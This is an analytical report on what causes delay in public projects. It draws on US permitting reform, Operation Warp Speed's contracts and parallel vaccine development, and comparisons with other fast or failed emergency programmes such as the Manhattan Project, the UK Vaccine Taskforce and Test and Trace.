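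In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would have stopped courts from cancelling or halting projects over flawed reviews, according to a summary by the House Natural Resources Committee. Similar terms became law on 3 December 2026 in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Challengers now have 150 days to sue instead of six years, and only people who commented on the review may do so. A court that finds a flaw can only send the review back for correction (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026).

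The shorter deadline for filing lawsuits may matter least. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, strongly opposed the bill but thought 150 days was enough time to sue, because opponents already file as fast as they can. The October version he analysed also sent cases straight to an appeals court, which removes a round of litigation. The limit on remedies is a bigger change. If it had applied in 2023, the appeals court could have made the Board correct its study of the Utah railway but could not have cancelled the approval.

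Critics object that a correction does little good once construction is finished. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that without meaningful remedies NEPA is almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. The act also makes it harder for a later administration to withdraw a finished permit (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026). That protects investors from political reversals, but Bookbinder warns that it could lock in permits that turn out to be too weak.

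No one has yet measured an effect of these changes on building times. The official medians stop at 2024, so the improvement since 2019 came before all of these changes. Medians also respond slowly to reform, because they count reviews in the year they finish, and many of those reviews began under older rules. The Council suggests following all the reviews that start in a given year, including unfinished ones. Even that method could mislead, since an agency can do much of its work before it publishes the notice that marks the official start. The new law provides a test of the theory about defensive writing. If fear of cancellation made statements long, they should become shorter now that courts can no longer cancel projects over them.

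### Rules for sites and rules for public bodies

Environmental review and local zoning are site rules, meaning they apply because someone wants to build in a particular place. Most American data centres stand on private land, so state and local authorities decide whether they go ahead. Liu and colleagues report that the new law will do little to stop local opposition. Opponents helped to block or delay at least 106 data centres in the first half of 2026. In November, voters and local governments approved more than 40 measures to pause or restrict construction, including at least 17 complete bans. The law should help more with the transmission lines that data centres need. A government-owned data centre would face a different mix of rules, because federal funding or federal land can trigger a NEPA review, while local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land.

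Administrative rules govern how a public body hires, buys and regulates, whether or not it builds anything.

| Rule | Public data centre | Chip register | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Local zoning | Usually, unless on federal land | No | No |
| Civil service hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procurement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rulemaking | Rarely | Yes, if firms must report | Only if it can issue binding rules |

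Companies that lose a federal contract can delay it by protesting to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), much as environmental lawsuits can delay construction. The GAO has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency normally can't go ahead with the contract in the meantime. A federal body that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies also generally needs approval from the White House budget office, after public notices of 60 and 30 days.

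Binding rules take longer still. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments, answer the important ones and issue a final version. Challengers then usually have six years to sue, and a court can set the rule aside if it finds it arbitrary. The 150-day limit in the new permitting law covers environmental reviews and doesn't change the six-year limit. But Congress can remove these steps when it wants speed. It has exempted export controls from most of them, which is partly why the Commerce Department can change the rules on AI chip exports without waiting for public comments.

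## How Operation Warp Speed worked

In 2020 the US government relaxed many of its usual rules to get Covid-19 vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran jointly with the Department of Defense, backed six candidate vaccines and helped the companies test, make and deliver them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, authorised the first one less than seven months after the programme began.

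### From launch to the first vaccines

Work on the vaccines started before the programme did. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020. In March and April, HHS funded vaccine development at Moderna, Sanofi and Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson. On 15 May the government announced Operation Warp Speed. Its goal was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

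Officials looked for vaccine candidates that could enter large trials by November 2020 and whose makers could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The six they chose used three technologies. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cells use to make the coronavirus's spike protein. A viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the spike protein itself. The table, drawn from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), shows the first production award to each company, for 100 million doses.

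| Company | Technology | Award | Amount | When the government paid | FDA authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | At milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | August 2020 | $1.0 billion | At milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | At milestones | None by January 2022 |
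| Novavax | Protein | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | At milestones | None by January 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | At milestones | None by January 2022 |

The first Americans outside the trials received Pfizer's vaccine on 14 December. By the end of 2020 the two departments had obligated (legally committed) about $13 billion, and by mid-March 2021 at least $20 billion. The government also doubled its orders, from 600 million doses in November to 1.2 billion by April, so the increase in obligations is not a cost overrun.

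### Paying before the vaccines existed

A company normally hesitates to spend heavily on a product it may never sell. In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it is approved, which removes the delay caused by uncertain demand. Pfizer's agreement was the purest example, because the government promised $19.50 a dose but paid nothing until the FDA had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it.

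The other five companies received money as they reached milestones, even without authorisation. The Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) describes these arrangements as commitments to buy vaccines even if the FDA never authorised them. The contracts GAO reviewed were less generous. The government could end Moderna's if the company failed to win authorisation, and it could end several others if it paid for work already done.

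Moderna's contract set a price of $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. In April HHS had also given the company $430 million for trials and development, or $4.30 for each of the first 100 million doses. If those doses bear the whole of that sum, each one cost

$12.25 + $3.00 + $4.30 = $19.55

This is almost exactly what Pfizer charged. The main difference was that Pfizer's shareholders would have lost money if its vaccine had failed, while in the other case the loss would have fallen mostly on taxpayers.

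The government also paid for large trials, which saved companies the time needed to raise the money. This mattered most for Moderna, which could not take the same risks as its larger competitors. Government researchers helped companies find trial sites and volunteers, and the military brought trailers to sites that needed more room.

### Running the steps side by side

Vaccine developers usually test in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 looks at effectiveness and short-term side effects in up to a few hundred, and phase 3 gathers more evidence from as many as several thousand. The largest trials in 2020 had tens of thousands of participants. Companies tend to finish one phase before starting the next, partly to avoid paying for the later phases, which cost the most, when a vaccine is already failing.

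Warp Speed companies overlapped the phases of their clinical trials, and every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1. This mainly cut waiting time between phases. One company told GAO that it took three weeks to review its phase 2 data and prepare for phase 3, which might normally take six months. The Institute for Progress gives similar figures for the FDA's review of all the programme's vaccines, but GAO's figures cover only one company's own work.

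At least half of the companies also began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They relied instead on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology, or ran the animal studies at the same time. But all six tested their vaccines on small groups before moving to large ones. The first two authorisations relied on trials that showed about 95% efficacy, with a median of two months' follow-up. A full licence application typically includes at least six months, so some of the speed came from accepting shorter follow-up at first.

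Companies also built up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. By January 2021, five of the six had started commercial-scale manufacturing, though the FDA had authorised only two vaccines. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw seven agreements to expand capacity, including at firms that made glass vials. Building up production early avoided the delay of equipping factories after approval, but risked equipping them for vaccines that failed.

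A simple rule shows when that risk is worth taking. Let p be the probability that the vaccine succeeds, F the cost of the factory and V the value of having the doses sooner. Building early wastes F whenever the vaccine fails, so it pays on average if

p × V > (1 − p) × F

If a hypothetical factory costs $500 million and its vaccine has a 30% chance of success, the expected waste from building early is $350 million. To justify that risk, early doses must be worth more than about $1.2 billion if the vaccine works. The Institute for Progress estimates that Covid-19 cost the United States $26 billion a day, so avoiding little more than an hour of that loss would justify the factory. The same risk would not be justified if early completion were worth only $80 million, as it might be for an ordinary public building.

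### Contracts, supplies and logistics

Much of the money went through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules and let the government and companies negotiate terms from scratch. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) examined six such vaccine agreements and found a median of 54 days between the request for proposals and the award.

The legal form can't explain this speed on its own. Eleven earlier defence agreements of the same kind took a median of nearly ten months, slightly longer than conventional weapons contracts, and the government bought Moderna's doses under an ordinary procurement contract. Officials also saved time by adding the vaccine work to existing agreements with four companies and by signing some awards before settling terms such as the total cost. Congress let lower-ranking officials approve the largest agreements and let the Department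 of Defense notify it afterwards instead of 30 days in advance.

HHS's contracting office lacked the people and expertise for the work, so the Army's contracting staff handled most of the large awards. The partnership avoided a staffing delay that looser rules alone would not have prevented.

The government dealt with shortages by giving vaccine manufacturers priority access to supplies. One manufacturer waited four to 12 weeks for materials that suppliers had shipped within a week before the pandemic. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make suppliers fill certain orders first, and by December 2020 it had given 18 vaccine supply contracts this priority. This meant other customers had to wait longer, and officials acknowledged that the ratings had begun to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. An internal military handbook, quoted in GAO's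 *COVID-19* (2022), called the law "not a miracle solution", since the country had been short of capacity for filling vials even before the pandemic.

Military logistics mainly reduced coordination delays. General Gustave Perna's team mapped each manufacturing step and its likely points of failure while trials were still running, and rehearsed shipping vials. Every vaccine had its own coordination team of health and defence specialists. According to the Institute for Progress, all agencies except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. Government staff inside many of the factories reported problems as they arose. When two plants lacked quality inspectors, the Department of Defense lent them 16 people. The State Department sped up visas for foreign engineers who had to install equipment.

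Coordination was far from perfect. Two companies told GAO that at first they had to give several agencies the same information and weren't sure who in the government made decisions. GAO also reviewed the programme's master schedule in 2021 and found that it lacked many of the links between dependent tasks. The schedule also had no valid critical path (the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest possible finishing date). Daily meetings with each company may have made up for the poor schedule, though nobody has tested this.

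### Why the programme backed six vaccines

Most vaccine candidates fail, so a government that needs one quickly has good reason to back several. If each of n candidates has the same probability p of success, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 30%, an illustrative figure. One candidate has a 30% chance, while six have a chance of

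1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%

Testing the six vaccine candidates one after another would give the same 88% chance that at least one works, but it could take years. Backing them all at once avoids the delay of starting again after a failure.

The results are not really independent, however. If mRNA vaccines had turned out to be unsafe, Pfizer's and Moderna's would probably both have failed. To see how much this matters, suppose that each technology has a 60% chance of working, and that a candidate has a 50% chance of success if its technology works. Each candidate still has a 30% chance overall (0.6 × 0.5). The chance that at least one of two candidates with the same technology succeeds is

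0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 45%

With three such pairs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. If all six candidates used one technology, the chance would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or about 59%. Adding more candidates would barely help, because the chance of success cannot exceed the 60% chance that the technology itself works.

All six vaccines also targeted the spike protein, so spreading the money across technologies did not reduce the risk that this was the wrong target. If that risk were 20%, and each candidate still had a 30% chance of success overall, the chance of at least one success across the three pairs would fall from 83% to about 73%.

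| Six candidates, each with a 30% chance | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 88% |
| Three technologies, two candidates each | 83% |
| Three technologies, with a shared risk from the target | 73% |
| One technology | 59% |

Officials also backed several technologies because they could not tell which would be fastest. No vaccine licensed in the United States had used mRNA or the type of non-replicating viral vector that Janssen and AstraZeneca chose, but both technologies looked quick to adapt to a new virus. Protein vaccines had a long record, including against hepatitis B and tetanus. The new technologies proved faster, and a government that had backed only the two protein vaccines would still have had no authorised vaccine in January 2022.

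This insurance was expensive. The three companies without an authorised vaccine by then had received $4.6 billion of the $8.75 billion in first production awards. The government may not have lost all of that money, since it paid by milestone and a vaccine could still be authorised later. But a project manager who judged each award separately would have counted half of them as failures.

### Missed targets and weak oversight

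The programme met its deadline for the first doses but not its production goal. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses to the government, about a fifth of the 300 million. Production then sped up, and the total reached 226 million by 29 March. Companies were by then releasing an average of 24 million doses a week, a pace that would take the total past 300 million in late April.

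Part of the trouble was in the factories. Emergent BioSolutions, which made vaccine for Janssen and AstraZeneca, could not hire enough quality control staff, and military personnel due to leave its site in mid-February 2021 had to stay until mid-April. Contamination at the company's Baltimore plant ruined up to 15 million doses of Janssen's vaccine that spring. In 2012 HHS had set up centres to make vaccines and drugs in a crisis, as CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* recounts. But GAO's *Medical Countermeasure Development* found that HHS had used the centres too little for them to develop their full capabilities, and that this affected Covid-19 vaccine production. Idle reserve capacity may therefore not be ready when a government needs it.

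Vaccination got off to a worse start than production. Officials had promised to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020. According to GAO, the government had distributed 12.4 million doses by 30 December, but only about 2.8 million people had received a first dose. By then, officials had changed the promise to making doses available, CBS News reported in *The COVID vaccine rollout is falling millions of doses short. Here's why*. The official in charge of distribution apologised for shortfalls in the first deliveries (Bay News 9, 2020). The watchdog group American Oversight says states received 20% to 40% fewer doses than they expected in December because federal officials had not allowed for quality control.

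Vaccination, the last stage, had received much less money and planning than the earlier ones. Before it began, the federal government had made about $340 million available to states and other local authorities to prepare, compared with the $13 billion it had committed to the programme by the end of the year. It planned to award $140 million of this on 15 December, a day after the first injections. Federal planners had worked mainly with states, so some county health departments and clinics did not know how many doses would come or when. Hospitals had to hire and train vaccinators while treating Covid-19 patients.

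Vaccination sped up within weeks, and by 27 March health workers had given 147.8 million doses. But the slow start suggests that the programme did much more to remove delays where a few large companies did the work than where thousands of local bodies had to act.

Speed also made the spending harder to follow. GAO found that the Department of Defense recorded $7.2 billion of agreements under the name of one firm that managed a group of contractors, so the public database did not show that nearly all of the money went to five pharmaceutical companies. Agencies also did not properly label at least $1.6 billion of the $12.5 billion they had committed through such agreements in response to the pandemic. Better records would have slowed the vaccines little, if at all, so this loss of transparency looks avoidable. The late notice to Congress was more of a trade-off, because a 30-day wait could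 have delayed awards.

The government also had limited control over the vaccines it had paid for. It negotiated a right to have another manufacturer make five of the six vaccines, but only in cases such as the original company stopping production or going bankrupt. The right did not apply if a company raised its prices sharply or if the government wanted more doses. Officials expected competition among several vaccines to keep prices down.

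### How much credit the programme deserves

Pfizer is the main reason to doubt that Operation Warp Speed produced a vaccine sooner. Its vaccine was authorised first, yet the company took no federal development money and did its own manufacturing. The government did commit to buying doses and gave Pfizer priority access to supplies, but demand for a working vaccine was so obvious that the company would probably have gone ahead without an American order. The programme may have had more effect on how many early doses Americans received than on when the vaccine was ready.

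Much of the science was also in place. Researchers had been developing mRNA treatments since the late 1980s and had tested the technology in animals. In 2013 a defence research agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million for its mRNA technology, and government scientists later contributed to the company's vaccine. Much of what the government did to speed up vaccine development in 2020 was therefore done years before Warp Speed, with money from an ordinary research budget.

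Other countries moved quickly too. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States, and AstraZeneca's on 30 December. Russia approved its own vaccine in August 2020, before any large trial had shown that it worked. An American programme was therefore not the only way to get a vaccine within a year, although the British examples are not fully independent evidence because AstraZeneca also received American money.

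The case for Warp Speed is stronger for Moderna, a smaller company that depended on public money for its trials and large-scale production. It still won authorisation only a week after Pfizer, and by the end of March 2021 it was supplying over 40% of the doses delivered each week. Without the programme, Moderna would probably have had fewer doses ready in December, and its trial result might have come later.

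The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that the programme saved 140,000 American lives and $1.8 trillion between December 2020 and May 2021. The estimate appears to count all the benefits of the vaccines, including Pfizer's, as benefits of Warp Speed. It would be fairer to compare these vaccines with the ones Americans would have had without the programme, but nobody can observe what those would have been.

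Even so, the programme need not have gained much time to be worth its cost. Suppose that vaccination eventually prevented a third of the $26 billion daily loss, or about $8.7 billion a day. A programme that cost $20 billion would then pay for itself by bringing vaccination forward by

20 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 2.3 days

The true threshold is even lower, because much of the $20 billion paid for doses that the government would have bought anyway. The programme was therefore almost certainly good value, even if it deserves only part of the credit for the speed.

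### When the model should work again

American politicians have called for a "Warp Speed" for problems such as Alzheimer's disease, and some people want one for AI. The Institute for Progress argues that for most problems the model would fail a cost-benefit test. It identifies four features that could transfer: a clear goal, financial incentives that reduce companies' risk, close coordination across government, and a willingness to streamline regulation. It points to five conditions to explain why these features worked in 2020.

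The model requires a target clear enough for a buyer to check. Officials could define a successful vaccine by its safety, effectiveness and number of doses. Removing carbon from the air would also suit the model, because inspectors can measure the tonnes removed. The model would not suit a new consumer product, because nobody knows in advance exactly what customers will want.

The science must also be mature. Warp Speed paid companies to finish, test and mass-produce vaccines based on decades of research. A purchase commitment for an Alzheimer's cure might attract more researchers, but they would still have to figure out how the disease works. Overlapping the steps also saves time only when developers already know what the steps are.

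A sound design also needs capable firms to produce it. Officials chose companies partly for their ability to make 100 million doses, and Emergent's difficulties show what can happen when a supplier lacks trained staff. A government can give capable firms money and lend them specialists, but it probably can't create an industry within a year.

A ready buyer matters most where the benefits go to people who don't pay. A vaccine protects those around the person who receives it, so private sales may reward its maker too little, which a government order can correct. If companies are already racing to sell a product, the government may mostly be paying them for what they would have done anyway, as it perhaps did with Pfizer.

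Political agreement is the hardest condition to reproduce. Warp Speed's board could make decisions without White House clearance, and its leaders reported to Jared Kushner, a senior adviser who answered directly to the president. Congress supplied the money and relaxed the rules. The Institute for Progress doubts that officials and companies could sustain such commitment outside a crisis. It also considers parallel manufacturing and military logistics specific to the pandemic, and thinks future programmes may not need them. But manufacturing before approval was one of the main ways Warp Speed saved time, so a programme without it would probably be slower.

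The arrangement was temporary even in 2020. The Department of Defense handed its part of the work to HHS by the end of 2021, and GAO found that HHS had assessed its workforce but had no strategy for filling the gaps. Borrowed staff can finish a product, but an agency that has to keep working after the emergency needs to recruit permanent staff before the borrowed staff leave.

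## What other emergency programmes show about the causes of delay

Operation Warp Speed changed funding, contracts, staffing and trial schedules all at once, so we can't tell from its success which change saved the most time. Other fast programmes removed only some causes of delay. Comparing them helps to separate the causes, especially where the same government did well at one emergency task and badly at another.

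### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb in the summer of 1942, and scientists tested the first one in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion then. Wartime law let the Army sign contracts without competitive bids. The Army could also claim scarce materials ahead of other users, and it used compulsory purchase to clear farms and small towns for its plants. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose.

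None of this removed the scientific uncertainty, so the Army paid for several methods at once, as Warp Speed later did with vaccines. The Army built plants to enrich uranium in three different ways, and reactors to make plutonium. When the first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, scientists already had another in development.

The project was new, but many of the people who ran it had done similar work. Its director, General Leslie Groves, had been overseeing military construction, including the Pentagon, and the chemical company DuPont designed and ran the plutonium plants. The forecasts were still inaccurate. The plan that President Roosevelt approved in December 1942 listed about $500 million of spending, a quarter of the eventual cost.

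### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

The British government set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it feared that civil servants alone didn't know enough to secure vaccines quickly. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the taskforce had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff by that December, 80 of them from outside the civil service. Its chair reported directly to the prime minister.

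Officials mostly shortened the approval process instead of abolishing it. Investments above £150 million still needed a full business case and a decision by the usual committee, but the committee took seven to nine days instead of four weeks. A new panel brought together the ministers whose consent these investments needed. For smaller sums, the Treasury let the business department approve up to £150 million without Treasury consent, compared with £70 million before.

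The government also accepted the risk of losing money. In June 2020 officials estimated a 26% to 77% chance of delivering a successful vaccine on schedule. By 8 December they had agreed to pay £914 million upfront under five contracts, only one of which promised a full refund if the regulator rejected the vaccine. The regulator approved the first vaccine on 2 December.

Again, the early estimates were too low. In June officials had expected each vaccine to cost £294 million on average. The first five contracts came to £2.9 billion, or £580 million each.

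Money and fast approvals did much less to speed up a new vaccine factory. In May 2020 the government announced £93 million to expand the factory's role and move its completion from summer 2022 to summer 2021. By August officials didn't expect it to be fully working until early 2022, a gain of two or three months instead of a year. The larger role may account for some of the delay.

The vaccination campaign relied heavily on existing clinics and pharmacies. By the end of October 2021 the vaccine programme had cost £5.6 billion, and health workers in England had given about 87 million doses, six times as many as in the previous annual flu programme. Family doctors and pharmacies gave 71% of the doses at an average of £24 each, while dedicated vaccination centres cost £34 per dose. Part of that gap probably arose because the centres gave only 21% of doses, not the planned 41%, so their fixed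 costs were spread over fewer doses. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022), which gives these figures, attributes the speed partly to existing infrastructure and clear priorities. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* likewise credits Britain's established research networks, along with the taskforce and the willingness to fund vaccines at risk.

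### A German gas terminal and a Philadelphia bridge

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany urgently needed other sources of gas. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, wanted officials to issue permits within weeks by cutting German standards to the minimum EU law allowed, Clean Energy Wire reported. Parliament passed the LNG Acceleration Act on 19 and 20 May. For listed sites, the law let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment and shortened the period for public objections, according to Bird & Bird's *Hydrogen infrastructure on a detour* (2022). It also simplified public procurement for the terminals (Taylor Wessing, 2022).

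Builders at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, finished the pier, pipelines and power lines for an LNG terminal in 194 days, according to IENE's *Germany Inaugurates First New LNG Terminal*. The 26 kilometres of pipeline took five months. Early press reports put the cost at about $69 million, though the operator, Uniper, had not released a figure (ENR, 2022).

Germany didn't have to build the most complicated part of the terminal, a ship that stores liquefied gas and turns it back into ordinary gas, because Uniper had chartered one built in 2018. Olaf Lies, a minister in the state of Lower Saxony, gave much of the credit for the speed to the existing port and the early choice of site. The permit waivers were probably still essential to the record, since an ordinary environmental assessment could have taken longer than the whole project. But if Germany had needed a new terminal on land, the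 same waivers would have saved a smaller share of the time. The 194-day figure also doesn't account for any environmental damage that an assessment might have prevented, and an environmental group had lodged a complaint against the project.

The repair of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia was smaller and even faster. On 11 June 2023 a petrol tanker caught fire under the motorway and part of a bridge collapsed. The road carried about 160,000 vehicles a day, and officials at first expected repairs to take months, according to PBS. Governor Josh Shapiro declared a disaster the next day, which let the state hire a contractor without inviting bids (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Crews worked around the clock, and six lanes reopened on 23 June.

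The road that opened after 12 days was temporary. The permanent bridge took until May 2024, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2024), so the complete repair lasted about 11 months. The state's task was also unusually simple because it was replacing a road on the same route. Nobody had to choose a corridor or persuade new neighbours to accept a motorway. Shapiro acknowledges, in an account published by the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, that most projects wouldn't qualify for a disaster declaration.

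Neither case shows that waivers make building cheaper. A contractor that faces no rival bidders and works through the night may well charge more, and both governments had good reason to pay for speed.

### Madrid's metro without an emergency

Madrid built quickly and cheaply without a crisis. Between 1995 and 1999 the region added 35 miles of metro for about $2.8 billion in 2024 prices, according to Works in Progress:

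$2.8 billion ÷ 35 miles = $80 million per mile

New York spent about the same total on a 1.5-mile extension of its 7 line, or almost $1.9 billion per mile. London's Jubilee Line Extension, from the same period as Madrid's programme, cost nearly ten times as much per mile as Madrid's lines.

Manuel Melis, who ran the Madrid programme, led a team of nine engineers from the regional government. He told Railway Gazette that officials made decisions within 24 hours and that a determined minister kept the project moving. He avoided external project managers because separate contracts for construction and supervision would have added months. Madrid also used modular designs and proven technology, according to the Association for Project Management.

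Melis was describing his own success, and Madrid had other advantages. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that the region's soft, consistent soils suit tunnelling machines, and that the costs of individual lines are hard to establish. But soil can't easily explain the whole cost gap with New York, where the Transit Costs Project traced much of the excess cost to oversized stations, custom systems and weak procurement. Madrid's small team also shows that in-house capacity doesn't require a large staff, as long as the engineers have enough authority and experience to make decisions.

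### Emergencies the same states handled badly

Early Covid testing went badly in the United States, months before Warp Speed delivered its vaccines. The first test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, sent to public health laboratories were faulty, which delayed the national response, according to the laboratory newsletter Dark Daily. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found weaknesses in how the agency developed the kits and in its wider laboratory quality control. The title attributes the failure to these weaknesses, but the report also says, more cautiously, that they "may have contributed" to it. The CDC eventually produced a working test.

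The FDA then relaxed its rules so that other organisations could supply tests. According to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a 'cost'*, this brought tests to market quickly but reduced their quality. The looser rules made permission easier to get, but they also removed some of the checks that would have caught bad tests.

Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, but it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and had stopped widespread community testing by March. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) found in its 19 November report that the country was unprepared to run a system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating those infected.

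NHS Test and Trace, the service that the government created for England, did not lack money. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) reports that it spent £13.5 billion in 2020–21 and let 964 contracts worth £14.1 billion. Its budget for the year was £22.2 billion, which gives a cost overrun of

(13.5 − 22.2) ÷ 22.2 × 100% ≈ −39%

The programme succeeded by that measure, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Third Report* (October 2021) concluded that it had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of transmission and helping people return to normal life. England had gone through two more lockdowns since October 2020, according to Wired-Gov's summary of the report. The committee also criticised the programme's continued reliance on contractors, who earned an average of £1,100 a day, according to The London Economic.

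Test and Trace expanded capacity, carrying out 102 million community tests between November 2020 and April 2021. But tests reduce transmission only if infected people then stay at home, and the inquiry found that people asked to isolate received too little financial and practical help. Part of the failure therefore came from the policy on support for isolation, which the testing service couldn't change by hiring better managers.

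Britain's emergency purchases of protective equipment show more directly what happens when officials hurry procurement. The government fast-tracked offers from suppliers whom ministers knew, and the Covid inquiry found that the government wasted the equivalent of €11 billion on defective or unused equipment, according to The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026). The inquiry's chair called the fast track "misguided". The inquiry's report recommended a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*, 2026), which suggests that the government lacked skilled buyers as well as time.

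### Why successes alone mislead

Failed emergency programmes often waived rules, as did nearly all of the famous successes. People who want governments to build faster tend to study the successes and list what they had in common, which makes the waivers look decisive.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose governments run 40 urgent programmes and waive procedure in 30 of them.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
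|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure waived | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Procedure kept | 3 | 7 | 30% |

Waivers made almost no difference to the success rate, but a researcher who studied only the 13 successes would find waivers in 10 of them, or 77%, and might conclude that waivers work. The real success rates are unknown because nobody has compiled a list of urgent programmes that includes the forgotten ones.

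Comparing programmes within one country holds more factors constant. England's vaccination campaign and Test and Trace dealt with the same disease under the same prime minister, and both had billions of pounds, so differences in national wealth, law or political will can hardly explain why only the vaccination campaign met its main targets. However, giving a willing person an injection is easier than persuading someone with mild symptoms to give up ten days' wages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of good organisation.

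### Comparing the explanations

The table compares five explanations for delay with these cases and with the evidence on ordinary projects. The explanations answer different questions, so evidence for one often doesn't count for or against the others.

| Explanation | Supporting cases | Cases against | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimates | The Manhattan Project cost four times its 1942 plan; early British vaccine contracts cost twice the forecast | Both programmes were fast anyway; Test and Trace underspent and failed | Overruns, and delays against a plan |
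| Income and quality | Spending on US Interstates rose with family income | Madrid's metro cost about a tenth as much per mile as London's extension | Part of the rise in unit costs |
| Staff and contracting | Madrid's engineers; retirements in California; British protective equipment | The CDC had specialists and still sent out faulty kits | Unit costs and duration, and some overruns |
| Procedure | Wilhelmshaven; the temporary I-95 road; Interstate 696 | British protective equipment; the British vaccine factory | Mainly duration, and some unit costs |
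| Political priority | All four fast programmes; Madrid | Test and Trace; British protective equipment | Duration, in combination with other causes |

Low estimates are the best explanation for cost overruns, but they explain little about how quickly anyone can build. The Manhattan Project would not have finished sooner if Roosevelt had known its true cost in 1942, and he might have hesitated to approve it. A low estimate delays work mainly when the money runs out, which governments can usually prevent in an emergency.

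Income may explain why people in rich countries ask for noise walls and larger stations. It can't account for most of the gap between Madrid and London, because Londoners were nowhere near ten times as rich. Some of the rest may reflect geology or design choices that passengers value.

Procedure has the clearest effect on duration. At Wilhelmshaven and in Philadelphia, governments removed reviews or bidding, and builders started almost at once. The British vaccine approvals are stronger evidence, because the usual committee examined the same kind of business case in about a third of the time, so much of the normal four weeks was waiting time. But this saved only about three weeks per decision, which matters in a pandemic but makes little difference to a ten-year railway project.

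Political priority is harder to assess because almost every emergency programme has it. It brought money, waivers and quick decisions to the successful programmes, but ministers also prioritised testing and protective equipment, which were less successful. Priority therefore seems to help but not to be enough on its own. A committed minister may be able to provide it without a crisis, as in Madrid, though one city is weak evidence.

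Staffing and contracting have the broadest support as explanations for delay. They help explain differences in unit cost as well as speed, and the California study provides some evidence of cause and effect. The emergency cases add little on unit costs, since governments in a crisis will pay high prices to save time.

### When waiving procedure helped

In most of these cases, waivers saved time when a capable organisation was ready to start and had a clear goal. Pennsylvania's contractor had to restore six lanes of traffic. Uniper had to connect a ship to the gas network. British officials had to buy vaccines, and doctors had to inject them. In each case, removing a wait let people begin work they already knew how to do.

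Waivers did not give the failed programmes the expertise they lacked. British officials could buy protective equipment quickly, but they still lacked the skill to tell good suppliers from bad ones. Test and Trace had the money to hire contractors and buy tests, but it still had to learn how to run a national system while the virus spread.

The CDC's failure complicates this reading. In January 2020 the CDC would have looked like a capable organisation, and its goal was a test that worked. It failed because of weak quality control, which outsiders might not have noticed. Calling an organisation capable only after it has succeeded would be circular. A fairer indicator is whether it has recently done the same job at a similar scale. Britain's health service, which already ran 17 other vaccination programmes, meets that standard, and Test and Trace doesn't. But the CDC arguably meets it too,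 so recent experience improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it.

The Manhattan Project is a different kind of counterexample because no organisation had made plutonium on an industrial scale by 1942. The government created that capacity in about three years by giving experienced engineers and companies an enormous budget and accepting that some methods would fail. The Vaccine Taskforce also assembled a new team within months, with two-fifths of its members from outside the civil service. Governments can therefore build capacity during an emergency if the necessary skills exist somewhere and they can recruit or hire the people who have them. Waivers can speed up recruitment, but governments still have to find and hire these people.

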